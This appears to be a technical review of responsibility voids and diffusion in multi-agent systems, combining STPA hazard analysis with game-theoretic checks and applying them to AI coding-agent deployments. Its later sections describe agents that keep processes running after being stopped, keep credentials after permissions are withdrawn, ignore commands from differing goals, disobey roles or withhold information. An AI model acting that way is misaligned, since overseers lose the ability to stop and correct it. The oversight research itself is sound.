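|---|---|---|
| Gap | Nobody was tracking the helicopters deep inside the zone. | Neither controller freezes the account when two orders are waiting. |
| Overlap | The pilots and the commander's representative each thought an attack was theirs to authorise. | Each controller releases a different blocked order, and both orders go through. |
| Transfer | The en route controller never handed the helicopters over. | The program stops watching at the end of the day before the supervisor starts. |
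| Mismatch | The commander's representative was responsible for the decision, but the pilots controlled the weapons. | The supervisor answers for overdrafts, but the program decides which orders to block. |

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of controllers and commands. Three controllers with four commands each have 12 actions between them, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations before the analyst considers context or timing. Kopeikin addresses this with an algorithm that uses abstraction and automates part of the search. For example, an analyst can begin by treating the three controllers as one team and asking only whether anybody gives each of the four commands, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The analyst then works out who does what only in the cases that could be dangerous.

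When analysts work at the abstract level, they should keep a combination on the list if any detailed version of it could be dangerous. For the purchasing agents, "somebody orders" covers both a single order, which is harmless, and three orders, which cause an overdraft. An analyst who marked "somebody orders" as safe would miss every overdraft.

The last step is to explain how each unsafe combination could arise. Kopeikin and colleagues list nine features of teamwork to consider, including whether authority can change hands, whether members can join or leave, and whether the members' process models agree. Kopeikin tried the full method on a human pilot working with uncrewed aircraft, and found causes of unsafe behaviour that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging, but a second analysis often finds something new, especially when the analyst invented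 the method being tested.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) applied STPA-Teaming to aircraft that communicate by laser. To maintain a link, the aircraft must point their lasers very accurately and coordinate closely. Bishop found that they could lose the link through poor coordination as well as through individual failures. A void check would probably find a void here, since one aircraft can't maintain the link if the other turns its laser away. Reassigning duties won't remove this void because the task itself requires both aircraft. STPA-Teaming is more useful in such a case because it helps designers work out how the aircraft might lose the link.

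### When several agents could have prevented the harm

The steelworks' broken signal is an example of what logicians call diffusion of responsibility. This is the opposite of a void, and it occurs when two or more agents could each have prevented the same harm. Jiang and Naumov illustrate it with two factories on a river where the fish die only if both pollute. If both do, each is responsible, because either could have saved the fish by not polluting.

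Jiang and Naumov treat this overlap as a fault because each factory can pollute and then blame the other, even though having more agents able to prevent the harm may sound like an advantage. The overlap can also lead to the bystander effect, in which several people see a problem and each leaves it to the others to step in.

The three purchasing agents have both a responsibility void and diffusion. The overdraft is a void because no agent is responsible for it. Responsibility is diffused if nobody buys anything, since all three agents are responsible for that outcome. Each might have held back because it expected another to order.

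### What happens when agents take turns

A common way to reduce responsibility voids is to have agents act in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones did. Jiang and Naumov show that the result depends on the decision and sometimes on the order in which the agents act.

In one of their examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition. At the opening ceremony a woman and a man from each team must wear the same colour. The three forget to coordinate and turn up in red, white and blue, so the judges disqualify them. Nobody could have guaranteed a match, so this is a void. Choosing in turn would remove it:

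- If Ann chooses first, either man can then match her. If neither does, both are responsible, so the new order has replaced the void with diffusion.
- If Bob chooses first and Ann second, Ann can match Bob and Charles can match Ann. This also creates diffusion.
- If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, and neither man can guarantee a match before then. She alone is responsible if the team has no match, so there is neither a void nor diffusion.

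Taking turns helps much less in the death-row example, where the clemency board and the governor must both agree. In practice the board decides first. If it supports clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible for the execution. If the board refuses, the void remains, because the governor can't overrule the board and the board couldn't have saved the prisoner without the governor's support. If the governor decided first, the same void would remain when the governor refused.

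Taking turns can't remove existing diffusion either. If an agent could prevent a harm without knowing what the others were doing, it can still prevent it when it knows. Both factories on the river would still be responsible if one chose first.

The purchasing agents show several of these effects. Suppose A decides first, then B, then C, and each can see the earlier choices.

| A | B | C | Total | Who could have prevented the overdraft alone? |
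|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Orders | Orders | $18,000 | Nobody |
| Orders | Orders | Holds back | $12,000 | Nobody |
| Orders | Holds back | Orders | $12,000 | C |
| Holds back | Orders | Orders | $12,000 | B and C |

Agent A can never guarantee that the account stays in credit, because B and C can overdraw it without A. Once A has ordered, B can't guarantee it either, because C might still order if B holds back, and an order from B would overdraw the account before C has a turn. The first two rows are therefore still voids.

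In the third row, C sees that A has ordered and places a second order anyway. Only C could have prevented the overdraft, by holding back. The last row has diffusion because either B or C could have prevented the overdraft. Once A had held back, B could have limited the total to a single order by doing the same.

Taking turns has cut the number of voids from four to two, and one of the other two is now a case of diffusion. Since all three agents have the same options, changing their order would change only the names in the table. Although C goes last and sees everything, it can't do anything about the overdraft in the two remaining voids because it has no power to cancel the others' orders. C's position might therefore give the owners false reassurance.

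### Keeping a backup without confusion

To avoid both faults, a designer would have to make sure that exactly one agent could prevent each harm. In safety engineering this would often be a mistake, because nobody else could step in if that agent broke down or wasn't paying attention. The two-person rule for launching missiles creates diffusion on purpose, so that either officer can stop a launch by not turning a key.

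The formal definition can't distinguish useful backup from dangerous confusion, because it leaves out duties. Suppose the program must freeze the account at the second order, while the supervisor must do so only if the program reports a fault or stops responding. Either could prevent an overdraft, so the design has diffusion. But their duties specify who should act first and when the other should take over. If the owners had told both only to "watch the account", the game model would be the same, and each might leave the job to the other.

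When two controllers can do the same job, engineers tend to keep both and write down which has priority. *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach* (Poh, Leveson and Copeland, 2025) suggests first working out everything that has to be controlled to fly an aircraft safely. Designers can then compare ways of dividing those responsibilities between the pilot and the automation. This makes it easier to see when they have given the same job to both and to decide whether they meant to.

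A written rule does not always settle who has authority. The no-fly zone's rule gave one controller priority and named a backup. Pilots who met an unidentified aircraft were to contact the commander's representative, or the AWACS crew if he was unavailable. But the rule allowed exceptions for imminent threats, and the pilots and the representative understood their authority differently. The representative also took "engaged" to mean that the pilots were going in for a closer look. By the time he could have corrected them, they had fired.

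Backups also have to monitor the controller they might replace, which takes time. Neogi and colleagues describe a simulated drone delivery service with five vehicles and 60 flights, in which one vehicle had a failing battery. The researchers tried several ways of having agents check on one another, and none detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on which agents had what information and when they checked. When agents were busy, they postponed their checks until it was too late. Neogi and colleagues add that people usually don't notice a missed check when everything is going well, so a backup could stop working long before anyone needed it.

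But rules that are too strict could prevent a backup from helping in an unforeseen emergency. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and no checklist or procedure covered more than 45% of those malfunctions. A priority rule should probably set who acts first without forbidding others to act.

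The purchasing agents need a stricter rule, because a well-meant extra order would overdraw the account. The owners could create a single permission to buy, which the agents pass between them. The payment software would accept an order only from the agent holding the permission, and would then suspend the permission until the owners had topped up the account. No sequence of choices by the agents could then overdraw the account, as long as two agents never held the permission at once.

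That makes the handover dangerous. If B receives the permission before A has given it up, both can order. The owners should therefore make A give it up first, even though there may then be a short time when nobody can order, which is only a nuisance. For the Black Hawks, the opposite rule would have been safer, with the en route controller watching the helicopters until the zone controller confirmed that he was watching them.

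## Turning the control structure into a model a computer can check

An analyst can check three purchasing agents and a supervisor by hand, but checking twenty agents would require a computer. A computer can't work from the control structure alone, because the diagram's labels are in ordinary English and leave many details for the reader to fill in. Someone first has to rewrite the diagram as a game model.

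Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, use a fairly typical game model. It specifies the states the system can be in, the actions open to each agent in each state, the states each agent can't tell apart, and what can follow from every combination of actions. Most parts of a control structure have a counterpart in such a model:

| Control structure | Game model | Supervised account |
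|---|---|---|
| Controller | Agent | The supervisor and agents A, B and C |
| Control action | Action available in a given state | Freeze the account; place an order |
| Process under control | States, and the results of actions | The balance and the waiting orders |
| Feedback | Which states an agent can tell apart | With a screen, the number of orders |
| Decision rule | One of the agent's uniform strategies | "Freeze at two or more orders" |
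| Hazard | Forbidden states | The agents have committed more than the account holds |
| Worst-case environment | All possible moves by the others | Any combination of orders |

The decision rule is only a partial match. STPA analysts study the rule a controller actually follows, while a void check passes if the agent has any suitable uniform strategy, even one it would never use.

The worst-case environment also needs care, because it includes chance events as well as other agents. If the bank's software ignored one freeze in a million, the supervisor could no longer guarantee anything, and a strict void check would count every overdraft as a void.

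Gladyshev and colleagues avoid this problem by adding probabilities. In one of their examples, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and a medical adviser can choose among three treatments that lower the risk to 55%, 30% or 10%. No treatment guarantees survival, so under the usual definition the adviser is never responsible for a death. They propose holding the adviser responsible for choosing either of the riskier treatments, whether or not the patient dies.

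That rule can be too strict, because a self-driving car could always lower its risk of an accident to zero by parking. The paper therefore also defines responsibility for raising a risk above its current level, and shows how to express a fixed limit on risk. An engineer whose equipment sometimes fails would need to use one of these definitions or assume that the equipment works.

### What has no counterpart

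A plain game model doesn't represent assigned duties. The model of the account is the same whether or not the owners have told the supervisor to watch it. Engineers could make up for this by keeping a list of duties alongside the model. For each hazard, they would check whether the agent with the duty to prevent it has a strategy for doing so, not just whether some agent does.

False beliefs don't translate well either. In the model that Gladyshev and colleagues use, an agent can be uncertain but never mistaken, because anything it knows is true. A logician can still represent some wrong process models as uncertainty. For example, if the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors were its only feedback, its computer couldn't distinguish touching down from unfolding the legs, and no uniform strategy would cut the engines only after touchdown. But the model can't represent a supervisor who clearly sees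 two orders and mistakes one for a duplicate.

A game model also contains facts that a control structure leaves out. The diagram can show that a program and a supervisor both control the account, but not what happens if one freezes it just as the other releases an order. The logician has to specify the result, who acts first, and what each has seen by then. Having to ask the bank for these details may be one of the more useful parts of the exercise.

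### Generating the unsafe contexts

Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, made the search for unsafe control actions precise enough for software to do much of it. He describes each one using four parts:

- the controller;
- whether the controller gives or withholds the command;
- the command;
- the context.

The combination must also be able to cause one of the listed hazards.

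A context is a set of values for the variables in the controller's process model. For a controller that opens train doors, the variables are whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether someone is in the doorway and whether there is an emergency. Engineers can usually list the controllers, commands, variables and values long before they have a detailed design. Software then generates every combination, and the engineers cross out the harmless ones. For commands that are safe to give, they also consider whether giving them too early or too late would be hazardous.

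The supervisor's freeze command makes a small example. Suppose one purchase may already have gone through, so the balance is either $10,000 or $4,000. Suppose also that the owners have become stricter about needless freezes, and H-2 now covers any freeze while the account has enough money for at least one $6,000 order. H-1 is still the hazard that the agents commit more than the account holds. Two balances and three possible numbers of orders give six contexts:

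| Balance | Orders waiting | If the supervisor freezes | If the supervisor doesn't | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | None | H-2 | Safe | Leave open |
| $10,000 | One | H-2 | Safe | Leave open |
| $10,000 | Two or more | H-2 | H-1 | Conflict |
| $4,000 | None | Safe | Safe | Either |
| $4,000 | One | Safe | H-1 | Freeze |
| $4,000 | Two or more | Safe | H-1 | Freeze |

The software would generate 12 candidates, since the supervisor can give or withhold the command in each context. Six of them are hazardous. The software can also work out the requirements in the last column from these six. The supervisor must give the command wherever withholding it is hazardous, and must not give it wherever giving it is hazardous.

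In the third row, no action meets both requirements. Thomas proposes an automatic search for such contexts. If giving and withholding a command lead to different hazards, as here, two safety goals conflict. If both lead to the same hazard, he calls it a fundamental design flaw. When the owners have ranked their hazards, a computer can choose the action with the less serious hazard, but he thinks engineers should usually look for a better design. For the account, such a design could include a command that refuses individual orders.

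Thomas gives a more serious example from a nuclear power plant, where a valve can isolate a steam generator from the rest of the cooling system. If a tube inside the generator ruptures, leaving the valve open can let radioactive coolant spread. Closing it takes away cooling, which is dangerous if the backup systems can't compensate. The computer can find this conflict, but people have to decide how to resolve it. Thomas assumed that it may be best to keep the valve open in this situation, and said that experts should review the assumption.

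A conflict is a reason to look for a void, but it doesn't prove one exists. It shows that once the context has arisen, one controller can't avoid both hazards with one command. Another agent might have been able to prevent that context.

The search can also miss a void. In the original example, the balance was always $10,000 and a freeze was needless only if one order or none was waiting. A table for that example would show a safe action for every context and therefore no conflicts, but the supervisor without a screen couldn't tell which context applied and still had eight voids. STPA analysts would look for this problem in their next step, when they ask why a controller might choose wrongly. A logician could add it to the search by grouping the rows that look the same to the controller and checking whether each group has one action that is safe in all its rows.

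### Checking the duties automatically

Software can also check assigned duties if someone writes them in a suitable form. In *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis*, Simpson (2017) formalised the responsibility diagrams of Sommerville and others and developed a program to analyse them.

These models contain responsibilities, actors and resources. An actor can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Fulfilling a responsibility may require particular actors, resources or other responsibilities, and may produce new resources. Simpson also distinguishes the actor who answers for a responsibility from the actor needed to carry it out. A British government minister answers for a department's work, for example, but the department depends on its most senior civil servant to run it.

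The program makes five checks:

- **Overload** means that too many responsibilities need the same actor. The limit was initially four, and the modeller can give demanding responsibilities more weight.
- **Unassignment** means that a responsibility has no actor to carry it out, or that no responsibility produces a resource.
- **Reliance** means that an actor can't do its job until another actor has done theirs. A student can't sit an exam that the lecturer hasn't written.
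- **Criticality** measures which parts of the system are the most vulnerable single points of failure.
- **Discharge** covers the whole model and tests whether the actors can fulfil each responsibility, taking account of any alternatives or fallbacks.

Simpson didn't automate checks for two of the weaknesses Sommerville described, duplicated responsibility and responsibility that nobody has communicated to its holder. The models don't directly represent either one. The warnings also need interpretation. For example, a police force may appear overloaded only because the modeller listed its duties in more detail than everyone else's.

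The unassignment check would probably flag the blind supervisor, because the responsibility "keep the account in credit" needs both the supervisor and a list of waiting orders, and nothing in the system produces that list. The discharge check might miss the problem, because a resource with no producer counts as available by default. Neither check would help if the modeller forgot that the supervisor needed the list.

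The discharge check is also much weaker than a void check, because it tests whether actors and resources are available but not whether other actors might undo their work. If the owners made agent A responsible for the total and gave it a list of orders, the responsibility would pass the check, but B and C could still overdraw the account.

### The cost of a void check

The simplest game model is a table with one row for each combination of choices. For n agents with two choices each, the table has 2ⁿ rows, which is 8 for three agents, 1,048,576 for twenty and more than a trillion for forty.

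Once a computer has the full table or tree, the check is fast. Shi proves that for fully informed agents who take turns, the time needed grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the length of the statement being tested. Computer scientists generally regard such polynomial growth as manageable, but the tree itself may be enormous.

A formula can describe the same harm much more briefly. If a, b and c stand for "A orders", "B orders" and "C orders", the account goes overdrawn exactly when this is true:

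(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

If twenty agents shared the account, the formula would need 190 pairs, while a table would need about a million rows. But the computer still has to account for all the combinations the formula covers.

Jiang and Naumov work out how hard this is in a simple setting, where agents act once each in a fixed order and see all earlier choices. To show that a design has no voids, a computer has to establish a statement with three layers:

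1. **For every** sequence of choices that ends in harm,
2. **there is** an agent who had another choice available, such that
3. **for every** way the later agents could have acted, no harm would have followed.

Problems with this pattern form the class Π₃, where the 3 is the number of layers. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for voids is Π₃-complete, meaning that it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it.

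Checking that a model is free of diffusion takes only two layers of quantifiers. For every harmful sequence and every pair of agents, at least one of the two must have lacked a safe choice, meaning that whatever that agent chose, later agents could still have caused harm. The problem is Π₂-complete.

Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for both faults together is Π₂-complete, which is surprisingly easier than checking for voids alone. This may not help safety engineers much, because a design passes the combined check only if exactly one agent could have prevented each harm, so any design with a deliberate backup would fail.

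No known method solves all problems of either kind in polynomial time, and one can exist only if P equals NP, which is an open question. These results concern the hardest cases, though, and particular designs can be much easier. For example, if twenty purchasing agents are interchangeable, only the number of orders affects the balance, so there are 21 totals to consider instead of about a million combinations.

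Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a further reason to expect void checks to be slow. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values makes a certain kind of logical formula true, takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking formulas for voids is at least as hard, so it would have taken exponential time too. That October, an AI system from OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

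The refutation doesn't affect the proofs by Jiang and Naumov, which don't rely on the hypothesis, and it leaves open whether P equals NP. It also doesn't automatically give a faster way to check for voids, because that check has three layers and 3-SAT has only one ("there is").

### What current tools can handle

An agent's limited information makes the search harder even when the computer has the full model. Strategies have to be uniform, meaning that the agent takes the same action in all states it can't tell apart, so the computer can't choose the best action for each state separately. A supervisor whose screen shows zero, one, two or three orders has two possible actions in each of four situations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 uniform strategies. With twenty distinguishable situations, there would be more than a million.

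Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, tested tools for this kind of search. One set of tests checked whether a player in the last few tricks of a bridge game had a winning strategy based only on the cards that player could see. MCMAS, an established program, tried to find an exact answer. Kurpiewski's own program made two easier calculations. One underestimates what the player can achieve, so it is reliable when it shows that the player can win, while the other overestimates it and is reliable when it shows that the player can't. If neither calculation gives a reliable answer, the question remains open.

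| States in the model | Exact search | Approximation, fastest version |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.12 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 346 | 2.4 hours for one hand-made game; most random games unfinished | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 12,953 | Unfinished | 0.06 seconds |
| 617,897 | Unfinished | 5.5 seconds |
| 70,094,091 | Unfinished | About 75 minutes for one hand-made game |

The approximation settled every standard bridge game it completed, but it ran out of memory on random games of the largest size. It reached no definite answers on a model of drones flying over a map, even when the model had only 330 states. A different search method found a strategy in 90% of those cases, but it ran out of time when the model had 10,648 states.

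Seventy million states is roughly what 26 independent yes-or-no choices would produce, while the exact search ran into difficulty at the equivalent of eight or nine such choices. A few agents making many decisions can produce just as many states, so these figures are not limits on the number of agents. Kurpiewski also tested whether one player could reach one goal, but a void check would have to repeat a similar search for each agent and at different points in the process.

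### Starting with less detail

STPA analysts keep their work manageable by starting with a rough model and adding detail where needed. In the train example, Thomas uses a single variable, "emergency", for anything that requires evacuation, because the door controller's basic rules don't depend on whether the cause is fire, smoke or toxic gas. Speed has two values, moving and stopped. Four two-valued variables give 16 contexts, and he combines those where some variables don't matter to get a table with six rows.

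Software can add the detail later if engineers specify how each variable depends on the sensors. The detailed version of the door example has ten sensor inputs with two values each, which makes 1,024 combinations. The software can combine these into a much shorter set of rules, so engineers don't have to read them all.

The rough values still have to cover every possibility. Thomas points out that "open" and "closed" leave out a door that is partly open.

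A logician could start a void check in the same way, by building a rough model and refining only the parts that can lead to harm. But leaving out detail can change who seems able to prevent the harm. It can hide a void in at least two ways:

- **The model may combine agents that really act separately.** If A and B become one agent, the overdraft voids disappear from the model, although the real A and B have no way to decide together. Analysts using STPA-Teaming can safely treat several controllers as one while they search for dangerous combinations, but a logician can't do this when testing who could prevent the harm.
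- **The model may give an agent too much information.** Suppose orders cost either $3,000 or $6,000 and the supervisor's screen shows how many are waiting but not their prices. Two orders might total $6,000 or $12,000. A rough model in which the supervisor simply sees "too much ordered" would hide the fact that the supervisor can't tell these cases apart.

Leaving detail out of a model can also produce a false void. If the model distinguishes only "no orders" from "some orders", a supervisor who has to avoid needless freezes seems unable to choose correctly. In reality, a screen that shows the number of orders solves the problem. Letting other agents in the model make moves they can't actually make can also produce a false void.

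An engineer can choose whether a rough model risks inventing voids or missing them. To avoid missing any, the model should understate what each agent can see and do when it tries to prevent harm, overstate what the other agents can do, and treat unclear states as harmful. If this model passes, the engineer can trust the result. A second model that makes the opposite choices can be trusted when it finds a void. Agreement between the two models settles whether a void exists, so the engineer needs to add detail only where they disagree.

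Kurpiewski tried a similar pair of rough models on the bridge games, ignoring differences between low cards the way many human players do. This reduced the largest game from 70 million states to 6.9 million and still gave a definite answer. Ignoring more of the differences reduced it to 1.4 million states, but then neither rough model gave a definite answer.

Some simplifications don't change the result. To test one of twenty purchasing agents, we can treat the other 19 as a single opponent, because a guarantee has to hold whatever they do. The only relevant difference is whether the 19 place no orders, one order, or two or more, which gives six cases when combined with the tested agent's choice to order or not. If the tested agent doesn't order, two of the others can still overdraw the account, and ordering only makes an overdraft more likely. Since the agents are interchangeable, none of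 them can guarantee that the account stays in credit, so every overdraft is a responsibility void.

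## Applying the checks to deployments of AI agents

The three purchasing agents are a convenient example because their commands, limits and information are short enough to describe in a paragraph. A company that lets AI agents write its software has many more controllers, several of them programs, and outsiders know only what the company publishes about them. Carlucci and colleagues tried to analyse such a company by applying STECA to its public documents, STPA to its commands, and a third method, FRAM, to how normal variation in its work could build up and become dangerous.

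### A developer reconstructed from public documents

The company in the study is a hypothetical, generic developer whose coding agent can change its code and infrastructure. The danger is that people could lose the ability to limit, audit, undo or stop those changes in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers assumed that the company had reasonable safeguards, such as restricted access to sensitive systems, automated monitoring and human review of code.

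STECA needs a written concept of operations, which AI developers don't publish, so the researchers wrote one from the risk reports and safety frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Californian and European law. In a first pass, they drew the control structure that these sources describe and marked the parts it needed that the sources left out. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with other evidence, including whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each one met, violated or unknown, treating every unknown as something for developers to disclose.

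The first pass gave 15 controllers, 21 control relationships and about 50 findings. The sources go into detail about monitoring and code review but contain much less about who sets the policies behind them. Four control actions had no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models;
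- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California's SB 53 requires both the risk assessment and the incident reports, so outsiders might expect to learn who is responsible for them.

Four safeguards had a similar problem in how they themselves are overseen. For example, a program blocks any command that isn't on an approved list, but the sources don't identify who maintains the list. Reviewers look at one change at a time, so many small additions could make the list much looser without anyone having approved the overall result.

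Five of the 21 relationships also had no stated feedback. Two of these belong to the executive safety officer, who decides how far to scale up models and whether to deploy one before its audit is complete. An STPA analyst would ask what information the officer bases those decisions on.

According to Carlucci and colleagues, the officer's power to deploy early has no counterpart for narrowing deployment. But their list of relationships includes scaling decisions by the officer that can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, which makes the contrast less stark. The clearer gap is that no named person can pull a model back once it is in use and something looks wrong.

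Developers may have someone who can pause the AI model in time but not publish the fact, as the researchers acknowledge. An outsider could build two game models, one with such a person and one without. If only the first passes a void check, the outsider knows to ask the company whether it has such a person. A job title would not be a full answer, because the game model also depends on what that person can see and how quickly they can act.

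### Stopping an agent too late

For the STPA, the researchers used a simpler control structure with three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. Together, these have seven control actions, such as stopping a running agent or changing its permissions. A language model helped generate about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance grouped them into 35 general types. The researchers warn that this help may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

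The main example is an oversight team that stops an agent only after it has produced harmful code. The team may have recognised the problem at once but needed approval to act, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Automated systems may also have picked up the code before the team stopped the agent, in which case stopping it doesn't undo the damage.

The corresponding constraint is that the overseers must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action before the agent can complete it. If they can't, Carlucci and colleagues would slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers catch up. Holding back the output is especially useful for a void check because nothing the agent writes takes effect until the overseers have had a chance to act. The drawback is that harmless work has to wait too.

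In some of the other scenarios, a command may not do everything its name suggests. A stopped agent may have started other processes that keep running. An engineer may withdraw a permission while the agent still holds a credential issued under the old rules. If a logician models the engineer's "stop" action as stopping everything, the result of the void check will rest on a power that nobody has.

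The list also includes diffusion of responsibility, which a void check would pass because either controller could have acted.

### Drift without a failure

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). While an STPA analyst looks for commands that could be unsafe, a FRAM analyst assumes that the controls work as designed and asks whether everyday variations could still combine to cause an accident. The FRAM analyst lists the activities in a system and links them wherever the output of one feeds or regulates another. The analyst then considers what happens if several activities are at the poorer end of their acceptable range at the same time.

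Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, including writing code with the agent, merging the code, monitoring the agent and setting policy. They found four patterns, each of which would make an existing game model out of date:

| Pattern | How it develops | What the old model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards weaken together | Staff grant exceptions and drop alarms that never caught anything, while reviewers face more and more code. | How much reviewers notice, and how soon |
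| A new model meets old monitoring | An upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight, but staff tuned the monitoring to its predecessor. | What the agent can do, and what its monitors can tell apart |
| The agent's work becomes the standard | Agent-written code and tests accumulate, and staff judge new work against them. | Whether the feedback is independent of the agent |
| The explanation steers the review | Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code and look for what it leads them to expect. | Whether reviewers see the code with fresh eyes |

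The first pattern is worrying because the same policies shape how engineers use the agent, what it may do, how reviewers check its code and how staff monitor it. Pressure to work faster can therefore weaken all the safeguards together. A company might believe it has several layers of protection when the same fault would pass through all of them.

These patterns are plausible mechanisms, but nobody has measured them yet. FRAM depends on watching how people actually work, but the researchers had only documents about how people are supposed to work. FRAM also normally treats technology as predictable, which they had to change for an AI agent, and it assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls. They also report two patterns that they discarded, one because it was unrealistic given the company's safeguards and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

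Developers could check for drift by tracking figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They could publish summaries and give an auditor the full data in confidence.

### One controller and one AI system

STAMP treats every accident as a loss of control. An earlier study, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), uses this idea to classify the ways people could lose control of AI. It looks more closely at a single control loop, made up of a human controller, a system with AI inside it, and the commands and feedback that pass between them, and examines how the special properties of AI could make each part fail.

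Some failures begin with the human controllers. They may misjudge what an AI system can do, depend on it so heavily that they won't switch it off, or relax a safeguard because there have been no accidents, even though that may have been luck. Other failures begin with the AI, which may receive a command but not carry it out because it has different goals, or even because it understands the situation better than its controllers do.

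The worked case is a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags any that seem to involve a bomb plot. Staff check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats, and they can change the terms the agent looks for. In one scenario, the agent has found patterns that predict plots better than the staff's terms, so it no longer flags some chats that contain those terms. The staff notice this in a sample, take it for a mistake and make the agent go back to using their terms, which makes the agency more likely to miss a real plot.

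In terms of the void checks, the staff have a powerful enough command but no uniform strategy for using it. They should leave a better agent alone and correct a worse one, but both could produce the same sample. Comparing the agent's flags with plots the staff hear about from other sources would eventually separate the two cases, but this could take a long time because real plots are presumably rare.

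Barrett and colleagues found their framework straightforward to apply, but they designed it and chose the case themselves. They also exclude systems with several AI agents and systems in which nobody has overall control, which are where voids are most likely. Their classification is more useful as a set of prompts for examining each controller in a larger diagram.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a system with more parts, a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The controllers include the model, programs that validate its output, a voting procedure, a gate that controls what leaves the system and an on-call engineer. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors, either of which could happen while every part of the tool is working.

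### How often agent teams fail through poor coordination

Companies already have practical reasons to let their agents communicate directly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives the example of a human resources agent that, when someone joins a company, may need an IT agent to set up accounts and a finance agent to arrange pay. The paper also warns that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together. It describes six ways such a group can fail, including errors that spread from agent to agent, misunderstood messages, and agents that reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking them.

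*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known figures on how often this happens. It uses records of 1,642 runs from seven systems in which language-model agents worked together on coding, mathematics and general tasks, and sorts the failures into 14 types. About 44% of the failures involved the design of the system, 32% involved agents working at cross purposes, and 24% involved poor checking of the results.

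Other researchers often cite this study as evidence that most failures come from unclear specifications and poor coordination. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, puts the share at 79%, although the first two categories above add up to about 77%. Either number exaggerates how often problems with roles and communication cause failures. The design category includes failures where agents repeated a step (15.7%) or didn't realise they had finished (12.4%). The category for working at cross purposes includes failures where agents' actions didn't match their own reasoning (13.2%), which can happen to an agent working alone.

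Four types seem much closer to what an STPA analyst would look for:

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| An agent disobeyed its role | 1.5% |
| An agent withheld important information | 0.85% |
| An agent ignored what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| An agent acted on a wrong assumption when it should have asked | 6.8% |
| Total | About 11% |

The true share is probably higher than 11%, because these types describe symptoms, and a badly designed role can cause other symptoms. In ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company, and the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Making sure the chief executive had the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check of whether the program did what the user wanted raised it by 15.6%.

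These figures are weak evidence of how common responsibility voids are. Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the agents didn't complete their task, whether or not it did any harm, and they didn't examine whether a single agent could have prevented the failure. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also now well behind the best.

More recent studies suggest that clearer roles and more messages don't solve the problem by themselves. *ToMAS* (2026) notes that written roles reduce design failures, but agents still misread one another. *CooperBench* (2026) found that letting coding agents communicate did not improve coordination, because they broke commitments and failed to anticipate what their partners would do. *Global Coherence* (2026) examines teams that fail even though every agent is right given the information it has. Varying how the models reasoned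 didn't remove these failures, but assigning responsibility for the missing shared information did. This result is encouraging for STPA, because its analysts look for that kind of missing feedback.

Diffusion of responsibility seems to affect AI agents too. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a measurable bystander effect among them. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that groups of agents with assigned roles pursued business goals more effectively than individual agents but were less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) treats diffusion as one reason that a team of individually aligned agents can misbehave, and suggests giving a single agent authority over the outcome. If the agents only need to know which of them acts first, a written order of priority may be enough.

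There is less evidence about failures involving tools and stored information. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in discussions between agents, but warns that tool chains, persistent memory and shared files may produce other kinds. Tool chains, memory and shared files are also some of the hardest things to represent in a control structure.

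### What is hard to draw

An AI agent's role is often described only by a paragraph in its prompt, the written instructions it receives. A prompt can assign a duty, but it doesn't reliably prevent an action. If agent A's prompt tells it to order only once but the purchasing tool would accept a second order, a logician should include the second order among A's possible moves. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) argues that rules in prompts are not enough when agents' actions have outside effects, and lists places where designers can add firmer controls, such as tool permissions and approval gates. When modeling a deployment, it is therefore useful to take each agent's duties from its prompt and its possible moves from its permissions.

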